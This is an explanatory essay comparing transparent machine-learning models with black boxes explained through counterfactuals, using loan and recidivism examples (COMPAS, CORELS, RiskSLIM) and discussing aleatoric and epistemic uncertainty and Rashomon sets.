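# Transparent models or explained black boxes: counterfactual explanations and the role of uncertainty estimates

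## Transparent models, counterfactual explanations and two kinds of uncertainty

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to read scans, and courts in the United States use similar risk scores when deciding on bail and parole. The people affected by these decisions, and the staff who have to act on them, often want to know how they were made. An organisation can explain a decision in two main ways. It can use a model simple enough for a person to read, or keep one that nobody can read and tell people what would have changed its answer.

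A lender choosing between a transparent model and an explained black box for loan applications wants to predict defaults well, may not want competitors or applicants to see its formula, and has to give refused applicants some explanation. A hospital is more likely to worry about errors that nobody notices. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a research group that found its neural network was picking up the word "portable" in x-ray images, a label for the type of equipment that has no medical content. A regulator has to decide what to require of both lenders and hospitals. Rudin suggests a possible mandate that would bar black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a transparent model performs equally well.

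The choice is clearest for tabular data, in which each case is a row of named quantities, called features, such as income, debt or age. A person can check a short rule that uses these features, but a single pixel of a photograph means little by itself. Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

### Readable and unreadable models

A transparent model is one that a person can read and follow directly, such as a short scoring rule or a small decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an answer). Much of the literature calls such models "inherently interpretable". Rudin counts a model as interpretable if its form has been constrained, either to make it useful to its readers or to respect something known about the field, for example that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. For tabular data, the usual constraint is brevity, since people can hold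 only about seven items in mind at once. Transparency is a matter of degree, and a rule with three terms is much more transparent than a large model with a single constraint like the one on debt and risk.

A black-box model is one whose computation a person cannot follow, which Rudin says may be because the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as with most deep neural networks, or because its owner keeps it secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Publishing the millions of parameters of a neural network would not help most readers understand how it works.

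Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call interpretability "ante hoc" when the designer builds it into the model, and an explanation "post hoc" when a separate procedure produces it for an existing model. The same post hoc procedure can work on many different models, but its explanation may not match what the model computes. How closely the explanation matches is called its faithfulness. A transparent model needs no separate explanation, so this mismatch cannot arise.

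A made-up loan rule shows what a person can do with a transparent model. The lender knows each applicant's income and debt, both in thousands, and computes a score:

s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

The lender approves the loan if the score s is at least 0. The score also gives a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^−s), which is 0.5 when s is 0 and approaches 1 as s rises. This model is called logistic regression.

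An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Her probability of repayment is 0.27, and the lender refuses her. Anyone who has the rule can see why. They can also see that an extra thousand of debt offsets an extra two thousand of income, and that the lender approves exactly those applicants whose income is at least 20 plus twice their debt. The rule considers nothing else about them, so a critic who thinks another factor should count can point out that it is missing.

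### Counterfactual explanations

If the lender keeps the rule secret, or replaces it with a neural network, it can still give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would have given a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. In its general form, the explanation is that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and all the rest had stayed constant. The ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues describe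 it with a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs.

The applicant with income 40 and debt 15 has two simple counterfactuals. With an income of 50 she would have scored 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, and with a debt of 10 she would have scored 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. Either change would have got her the loan, as would a smaller change to both, such as an income of 44 and a debt of 12.

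Which of these changes is smallest depends on how they are measured. The cut in debt is half the size of the rise in income in money terms, but an applicant who expects a promotion may find it easier to raise their income. A computer can search for counterfactuals by minimising some measure of distance while requiring that the outcome change, but somebody has to choose the measure. Wachter and colleagues do not settle on one, and they think that several diverse counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one.

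Each counterfactual holds only if all other variables stay constant. If the applicant raises her income to 50 but her debt grows from 15 to 17, she scores 5 − 3.4 − 2 = −0.4, and the lender refuses her again. The lender's explanation was true, but it covered only one point. The two counterfactuals give her two points on the boundary between approval and refusal, whereas the rule would give her the entire boundary. Two points would be enough to determine the boundary if she knew it was a straight line, but with a black box she has no grounds for assuming that.

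A lender can use counterfactuals without anyone having to understand the model, because checking one takes a single run of the model on the changed input. This advantage is central to Wachter and colleagues' proposal. They contrast counterfactuals, which describe how a decision depended on facts outside the algorithm, with explanations that try to convey the algorithm's internal logic, which may involve millions of interlinked variables. They want explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires explaining the internal logic.

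A counterfactual explanation describes the model, and the model may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" correctly explains her belief, even if the belief is silly. Similarly, the lender's statement about an income of 50 is true of its rule whether or not people who earn 50 repay more often than people who earn 40.

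Researchers have listed several properties that a good counterfactual should have. A counterfactual is valid if the model assigns it the desired outcome. Sokol and colleagues add similarity, meaning a short distance from the original case, and sparsity, meaning few changed features. A plausible counterfactual resembles cases that occur in the data. The loan rule shows that a counterfactual can be valid without being plausible. An applicant with an income of 10 and no debt scores 1 − 0 − 2 = −1. A debt of minus 5 would raise the score to 0, which makes it a valid counterfactual under the formula. A poorly designed search procedure might return it, even though debt cannot be negative.

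Recourse means steps that a person can take to obtain a better decision, so a counterfactual can be plausible without offering recourse. For example, a counterfactual in which a refused loan applicant is ten years younger may be plausible, because many applicants are that age, but she cannot make herself younger.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The rule gives the refused applicant a 0.27 probability of repaying, an estimate that can rest on a great deal of knowledge or almost none. Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty here. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or from overlap between the classes in the data, and more cases of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can reduce it.

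Suppose we have tested one coin thoroughly and found it to be fair, but know nothing about another, so that every chance of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both. For the unknown coin, this figure is an average over all possible biases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use this example in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* to show that the average keeps no information about epistemic uncertainty. They also recall the statistician Ronald Fisher, who insisted that knowing two chances to be equal is very different from not knowing them.

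If each coin lands heads ten times in a row, the probability of heads on the eleventh toss is still 1/2 for the tested coin but rises to 11/12 for the unknown coin, because the evidence now favours a strong bias. The initial probability of 1/2 was correct for both coins, but it did not show how differently the two probabilities would change with evidence.

The same thing happens with loans. The lender may hold thousands of records of people with incomes near 40 and debts near 15, about 27% of whom repaid. More such records would not change that figure. An applicant with an income of 400 and a debt of 195 also scores 40 − 39 − 2 = −1, so the rule gives him the same 0.27 chance of repaying, though the lender may never have dealt with anyone like him.

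The kind of uncertainty matters when the lender has options besides an immediate yes or no. It can pass the unusual applicant to a loan officer or collect more records of high earners with large debts, and either step may change the estimate. For the ordinary applicant, more records won't help, and the lender can only decide how much risk to bear. If the lender must answer immediately, the distinction may not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often make this argument.

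The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Suppose the lender starts to record how long applicants have held their jobs. The new feature may separate applicants who repay from those who default, even when they look alike on income and debt, which would remove some of the aleatoric uncertainty. But a model with three features needs more data than a model with two, so the epistemic uncertainty tends to grow. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the meaning of both terms depends on the features, the outcomes and the family of models under consideration.

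That family is the model class, for instance all linear rules or all neural networks of a given shape, from which training picks one member. Epistemic uncertainty includes doubt about which member of the class fits best, which more data reduce, and doubt about whether the class contains a good model at all. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the second doubt is very difficult to capture, let alone quantify. Even within one class, many models may predict about equally well. Those whose error is within a small margin of the best form the Rashomon set, named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Two models from this set can have almost the same overall error and still disagree about a particular applicant.

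### Measuring the two kinds with an ensemble

A single model, trained in the ordinary way, outputs one probability and so cannot show epistemic uncertainty at all. The common remedy is an ensemble: several models trained for the same task, whose disagreement serves as the estimate. The calculation uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an outcome with probability p,

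H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, because the outcome is then certain, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. For the refused applicant, p is 0.27 and the entropy is 0.84 bits.

Let the M members of an ensemble give an applicant the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with mean p̄. Then:

- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the mean prediction
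- aleatoric uncertainty = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M, the mean of the members' entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

If we consider a single member, we set aside the question of which model is right, so the entropy that remains in that member's prediction must be aleatoric. Averaging that entropy over the members estimates the aleatoric part of the total. The rest comes from the members' disagreement. It cannot be negative, because the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. Information theorists call this difference mutual information. Here it measures how much we would expect to learn about which model is right by finding out whether the applicant repaid.

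Three ensembles of two members each, all with a mean prediction of 0.5, show the formula at work:

| Members' probabilities | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

In the top row, both models give repayment a probability of 0.5. In the bottom row, one model gives a probability near 0 and the other near 1, so nearly all the uncertainty is about which model to believe. A lender who looked only at the mean would see 0.5 in every row.

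This decomposition is widely used. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits its formal statement to Depeweg and colleagues in 2018 and describes it as standard for tasks such as choosing which new cases to label and spotting inputs unlike the training data. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but doubt that the two parts really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They also point out that ensembles of neural networks take a lot of computation to train and usually have only five to ten members, which makes the estimates coarse, especially for the epistemic part.

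The two counterfactuals for the loan increase the model's uncertainty, as measured by entropy. The smallest change that reverses a decision takes the applicant only as far as the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. At an income of 50, or a debt of 10, her probability of repayment is exactly 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, up from 0.84 when the lender refused her. A small change in the rule could therefore undo her approval.

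### Four positions

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for a transparent model from the start, since no explanation of a black box can be wholly faithful to it. She does not accept counterfactuals as a substitute, partly because the "minimal" change may differ from one person to the next. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual can give people what they need from an explanation without opening the black box. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) uses the classifier's own predictive uncertainty to find counterfactuals that are easier to interpret. Sokol and colleagues want a single transparent model that reports both kinds of uncertainty and yields counterfactuals as a by-product, but their own experiments estimated uncertainty with ensembles of 20 neural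 networks, which people cannot interpret.

Much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments can check, such as whether a transparent model predicts as well as a black box. If it does, the lender's remaining reasons for using the black box are secrecy and the work of building a transparent replacement. If it predicts clearly worse, the extra errors will harm somebody. Experiments can also check whether counterfactuals still hold after the lender retrains its model, which matters to an applicant who spends a year paying off debt because a counterfactual told her it would get her the loan. The proposals of Schut and colleagues and of Sokol and colleagues also depend on uncertainty estimates that are high where the model is unreliable, and a bad estimate could make poor advice look safe. There is also disagreement about what the law obliges a lender to disclose, and about whether a refused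 applicant can do more with a formula, a counterfactual, or a counterfactual that carries a warning about its own uncertainty.

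## The case for using a transparent model from the start

Rudin argues that if the owner of a black box still needs it, any explanation of it must be wrong for some inputs. By "explanation" she means a second, simpler model that reproduces most of what the black box does. If the second model gave the same answer as the black box on every input, the owner could discard the black box and use the simple model instead.

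Suppose the two models agree on 90% of loan applications. A refused applicant who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether she is among the other 10%. A loan officer can run both models on her file and find that both refuse her, but they may do so for different reasons. A simple model can copy a black box's answers almost perfectly while using completely different features. (The argument has less force against counterfactuals, since each one makes a claim about only a single input.)

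An explanation also gives the user two models to check instead of one. If the stated reason for a refusal looks odd, the fault may lie in the black box, the explanation, or both. A user can still learn very little from an accurate explanation. In Rudin's example, heat maps mark the parts of a photograph that a neural network relied on, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

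People who can read a model can account for what it leaves out. The COMPAS risk score, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. People who can read a model can also find faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the results, correcting the records and training again, so in her experience interpretability can improve accuracy.

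When a model is secret, outsiders may never learn why it failed. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the official air quality index with a company's proprietary model, as *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin adds that a company selling predictions is not necessarily harmed when they are wrong.

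Lenders sometimes reply that applicants would game a published formula. Rudin answers that a formula people can game is usually badly designed, because raising a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. This argument works for a feature like debt, since an applicant who pays off her debt to get a loan is a safer customer, but it works less well for a feature that is only correlated with repayment, such as the time of day people apply.

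### What COMPAS computes

The company Northpointe builds the COMPAS score from 137 questionnaire items. According to its documentation, it combines the items into subscales, such as history of violence, and adds the weighted subscales to two weighted age terms. It has not published the weights.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and accused the tool of racial bias. It reported that the score's error rates differed between black and white defendants, and that race helped to predict the score in a regression that allowed for age and criminal history. Northpointe rejected the accusation, using a different definition of fairness.

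In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue that the regression was unsound because it assumed that the score falls linearly with age. They looked at people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the documentation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, they fall by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after 50.

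Black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so a regression that gets the effect of age wrong could attribute part of that effect to race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the score, adding race to their models barely helped predict the remainder. Adding it to a random forest (an average of many decision trees) reduced the typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

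Their account also explains a black box, so it is open to the same objection as ProPublica's. They had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, and they say that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypothesis. The age curve also doesn't remove the difference in error rates, although they report that a model using only age is just as unfair by that measure. If Northpointe published the formula, nobody would need to guess how it uses age or race.

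A long questionnaire also gives clerks many chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, a 137-item form has a 75% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a three-item form. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible risk score, possibly because of such errors. They also describe a prisoner who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. He noticed the mistake only afterwards and could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score.

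Short forms do not prevent every data-entry error. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the court released the defendant, who committed a murder before his trial. Errors are easier to find when a form has few entries, but someone still has to check them.

### Rule lists and sparse decision trees

Rudin sets COMPAS against a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced from the Broward County data:

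1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On that county's data, the list and COMPAS predict arrests that do not happen at similar rates, and they also miss arrests at similar rates. Anyone can see that the list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and a defence lawyer could object to this in court. COMPAS may count being a young man just as heavily against a defendant, but a lawyer can't see that from the score.

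The comparison shows that a short rule can match one commercial product, COMPAS, which experts designed from surveys and theory without using a learning algorithm. It leaves open whether short rules can match the best machine-learning models. Rudin cites other studies in which transparent models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

CORELS searches for the rule list f that minimises

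(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

The same objective produces sparse decision trees if we count a tree's leaves, the end points that hold its predictions. Older tree algorithms choose questions one at a time, taking the best at each step, instead of optimising the whole tree. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

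A made-up example shows how this step-by-step approach can fail. A lender has equal numbers of salaried and seasonal workers. Half of each group must repay in monthly instalments, and the other half in one sum after the harvest. The salaried workers repay the monthly loans and default on the others, and the seasonal workers do the reverse. Asking only about the job or only about the schedule leaves 50% defaults in both branches, so an algorithm that looks one question ahead calculates no benefit from either. A tree that asks both questions has four leaves and makes no errors. With λ at 0.01, its total is 0 + 0.04 = 0.04, against 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 for a tree with a single leaf.

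Finding the best tree or list is much harder than growing one a step at a time, because the number of candidates is enormous. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without examining them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that general-purpose solvers for some problems of this kind have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. They still consider scale an important challenge.

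### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have made hundreds of these systems by hand. Rudin gives an example, produced by an algorithm called RiskSLIM, that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds one point for having at least two prior arrests, a second point if the number is higher still, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over.

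| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 3 and has a predicted risk of 88.1%. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1 and has a predicted risk of 11.9%.

RiskSLIM chooses the points b₁ to b_p, each a whole number from −10 to 10, to minimise

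(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

The sum runs over the n training cases. For each case, s is the total score, and y is 1 if the person was arrested and −1 if not. The penalty is therefore small when someone with a high score was arrested or someone with a low score was not. The second part adds λ to the penalty for each fact the system uses.

An analyst could instead fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its coefficients, but the results are often inaccurate. If five facts are each worth 0.4 points, rounding sets them all to zero, so a person with all five gets zero points instead of two. RiskSLIM searches only over whole numbers, so it might give one point each to two of the facts and drop the rest. It can fit a model to a large sample with a moderate number of features within minutes. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a scoring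 system by hand before RiskSLIM helped him.

### Additive models

A scoring system treats everyone on the same side of a threshold alike. A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Each f is a curve showing one feature's contribution, β₀ is a constant, and E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of repayment. The function g converts that probability to the scale on which the contributions add up. For loans, this can be the scale of the score in the earlier logistic rule, where 0 means a probability of 0.5. The age curve that Rudin and colleagues drew for COMPAS is an example of such an f.

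Suppose a lender has such a model with β₀ = −0.2 and these values on its two curves:

| Income | Contribution | Debt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.4 | 5 | +0.5 |
| 40 | −0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 or more | +0.7 | 15 | −0.6 |

The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores −0.2 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −1, as she did under the straight-line rule. But the income curve is flat above 60, so with her current debt she can't score more than −0.2 + 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.1 however much she earns. Cutting her debt to 5 would raise her score to 0.1 and get her the loan.

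The explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research, is a modern way to fit these curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it works. It is designed to reduce the prediction error, for instance the logistic penalty from the previous section, while keeping the model a sum of curves. The algorithm trains a small tree that uses only income to correct the current errors, then one that uses only debt, and so on through the features. It repeats this cycle many times, then adds up all the income trees to get the income curve, and does the same for each other feature. The algorithm fits several such models to different parts of the data and averages them. The average is still a sum of curves, so it is no harder to read.

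A model that adds up a separate curve for each feature cannot represent that a debt of 15 matters less to someone who earns 200. Explainable boosting machines therefore add terms for selected pairs of features, whose values a reader can look up in a two-way table. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists these machines and optimal sparse decision trees among the accurate, interpretable models now available to lenders.

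The people who train a transparent model can see how much it relies on each feature. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained one to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and found that sex was its fourth most important feature. They then searched for training settings that also reduced the gap between the shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners. With the new settings, sex fell to tenth place, and the model predicted almost as well as before.

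### Why an accurate simple model may exist

These methods are of little use if every accurate model for a problem is complicated. But Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She suspects that such sets are common because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

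Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into mathematics. They consider a complex model class that contains a simple one, as the class of all linear models contains the class of scoring systems. One of their theorems assumes that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's, where true error means error over all the cases that could arise. For errors counted as right or wrong, it then holds with probability at least 1 − ε that

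L* − √[(ln N + ln(2/ε)) / 2n] ≤ L̂ ≤ L* + γ + √[ln(1/ε) / 2n]

Here L* is the true error of the best complex model, L̂ is the lowest training error of any simple model, N is the number of simple models and n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, a million simple models and ε = 0.01, L̂ is at most 3.1 percentage points below L* and at most 1.5 points plus γ above it. If the assumption holds, a lender who trains only simple models can therefore learn roughly how well a complex one could do. The lender can't check the assumption, because it concerns cases nobody has seen.

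The theorem assumes that a good simple model exists. Semenova and colleagues use the Rashomon ratio, the share of a class's models that are good, to determine when this is likely. They imagine forming the simple class by drawing models at random from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random draw of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the draw must include 5,156 models for the same probability.

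People don't choose scoring systems at random, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. But they think the simple model classes used in practice may still be spread fairly evenly through complex ones. They also argue that a large Rashomon set guarantees a simple, accurate model if the measure of error is smooth and every complex model has a simple one close to it. The second condition is demanding. A lender has no reason to think that every neural network has a five-term score close to it, and so can't count on the guarantee.

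The theory does suggest an easy test, which is to run several standard algorithms before searching for a transparent model. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper from Rudin and her colleagues, says that a large Rashomon effect "correlates with" the existence of simple, accurate models, which is weaker than a guarantee.

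### Noise in the data

Rashomon ratios are often large for data on lending, health care and criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that noise in the outcomes is a major reason. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on chance events, such as whether he finds a job. This is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which the paper links to simple models in four steps.

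Noise makes a model's errors more variable. A model that errs in about 10% of cases has an error variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flipping a fifth of the outcomes at random raises its error rate to about 26% and the variance to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that such flips always increase the variance if they affect fewer than half of the outcomes.

When the variance is higher, error on the training data is a poorer guide to error on new cases. Analysts notice the gap when they test a model on records they held back from training, and they respond by choosing a simpler class of model. The paper simulates this with four datasets. As the researchers added noise, the decision trees that did best on held-back records became shallower.

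The last step is that good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees of a fixed depth, under assumptions that they say usually hold in practice. They assume, for example, that every leaf of a good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, and that the data include some features that cannot produce a good tree by themselves. They also calculated the share for trees or linear models on 19 datasets, and it fell as they made the class more complex.

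Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same model class. In a further experiment on 12 datasets, the researchers flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes and counted all the good trees of depth four. On average, they found more good trees as the noise increased.

A large Rashomon ratio means only that many models in a class are nearly as good as the best one. Even if 5% of shallow trees meet this standard, the best neural network may still beat all of them. The analyst's test on held-back records, not the ratio, connects simple models to complex ones, and the paper's simulations of that test compared deep trees with shallow ones and large collections of trees with small ones. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. They still call the greater accuracy of black boxes a "false premise",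 but their theorems do not establish this, so a lender still has to train both kinds of model and compare them.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) calls the Rashomon effect a central challenge, because models that fit the data equally well may process them in very different ways. If two such models disagree about an applicant, reading the model used to refuse her won't tell her why the lender preferred it. Rudin considers the choice an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. That is a good reason for the lender to look at several models, but the applicant may want to know who chose between them and why.

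### How long a model can be, and who can read it

A model can have a transparent form and still be too long to read. An additive model with 30 features has 30 curves and 435 possible pairs of features. Each curve is easy to follow, but nobody can keep them all in mind. Vidal and Ferry call simplicity a practical "proxy" for transparency, and much of the case for transparent models depends on simplicity. Even if Northpointe published COMPAS, someone would have to make 137 entries to get a score, with the same risk of typing errors.

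Rudin replies that even when a model is long, the reason for each decision can be short. She describes a lender that refuses anyone who has a short credit history and a bad past account; at least four bad accounts; or a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments. The model could have hundreds of such conditions, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies to her. That condition fully justifies the refusal and is exactly what the model computed.

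If three of a model's clauses apply to a loan applicant and the lender shows her only one as the reason for refusal, she can fix that problem and still be refused under the other two. A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats people in general also has to read the whole list of clauses. A model with five clauses is much better for both of them than a model with 500.

A model that a statistician can read may mean nothing to an applicant. Rudin's phrase "useful to someone" doesn't specify who, and most of her examples concern judges, doctors and analysts. The three kinds of model differ a good deal in how easy they are to follow. A judge could memorise a short rule list, and most applicants could add up the points in a scoring system. The curves of an additive model are harder because their values must be converted into probabilities.

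Applicants can benefit from a transparent model even if they can't read it, because a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator can read it for them. The prisoner with the miscalculated score knew which entry was wrong, and with the formula his lawyer could have calculated the correct score. A lender with an additive model can also do the calculation and tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of 5.

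## The case for explaining a black box with counterfactuals

A lender can find a counterfactual for a neural network by running the network on altered copies of an application until one is approved, even though the network has no curves from which to calculate it. Wachter and colleagues want organisations to explain favourable decisions with counterfactuals, as well as refusals.

### Reasons for keeping the black box

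A lender that chooses a neural network to predict defaults more accurately may gain little over a model that a person could read. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of four datasets. On German credit data, the network classified 77% of cases correctly, against 73% for the regression. On the other three datasets, which covered incomes, peer-to-peer loans and reoffending, the two models' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

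The lender may also depend on a model it built years ago and can't easily replace. Many search procedures for counterfactuals only need to run the model, so the lender can add such a procedure without rebuilding the model. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) links the popularity of post hoc methods in industry to this flexibility.

Another reason to use counterfactuals is that they do not require a model's owner to disclose it or limit its complexity, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. But they also see a tension between making these explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people could use counterfactuals to steal a proprietary model or to game it.

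Mothilal and colleagues tested how much a few counterfactuals can reveal about a neural network. They took one case and at most ten counterfactuals for it, then predicted the network's output for other cases by copying its output for the nearest of these examples. For cases close to the original, these guesses matched the network about as well as LIME, a standard method that fits a linear model to 5,000 sampled points. The guesses were meant to approximate what an applicant might understand, but a competitor could make them too. An applicant learns little about the model from one counterfactual, but a company that collects thousands could probably build a good copy. Counterfactuals offer even less protection against gaming, since an applicant can see from each one exactly what to change.

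The remaining reason is that most applicants can understand a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues doubt that anyone can meaningfully explain a large network's logic to lay people, and they worry that a law requiring such an explanation would prohibit many standard methods. Sokol and colleagues, who favour transparent models, concede that often only AI experts can understand them. Lenders therefore have a good reason to give applicants counterfactuals, but this doesn't favour the black box, because they can do the same with a transparent model.

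### The search for the smallest change

To train a model, a computer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its errors are small. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the data of one person, x, to find a counterfactual x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the output we want, and d measures distance. The first term penalises a counterfactual that misses the desired output, and the second penalises one that is far from the original case. The number λ sets the balance between them.

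For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. If five customers have incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the MAD is 10. The MAD would still be 10 if the richest customer earned 900, so a few extreme values do not distort it.

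Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt, and take the applicant from the earlier loan rule, with an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Raising her income to 50 is a distance of 10/10 = 1, and cutting her debt to 10 is a distance of 5/4 = 1.25. Raising her income to 44 and cutting her debt to 12 is a distance of 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the one that changes only her income. If debts varied more, with a MAD of 8, cutting her debt to 10 would be nearest, at 5/8 = 0.625. With a straight boundary, the best change to a single feature is always at least as near as any mixture, so this measure tends to give sparse counterfactuals.

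The computer has to repeat the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. Suppose the target is a repayment probability of 0.5, the lender's threshold. With λ = 1, the best solution is to leave the application unchanged, because the penalty for missing the target is only 0.05. With λ = 100, the best solution is an income of 49.2, and with λ = 1,000 it is 49.9.

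At each stage, the computer makes many small changes, each of which lowers the total. With a neural network, the search can stop at a point that is better than those nearby but worse than one further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals.

They tested the method on a network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for changes that would give an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and lowered another's to −1.6. With the MAD-scaled distance, neither student's grade average changed, and the first needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

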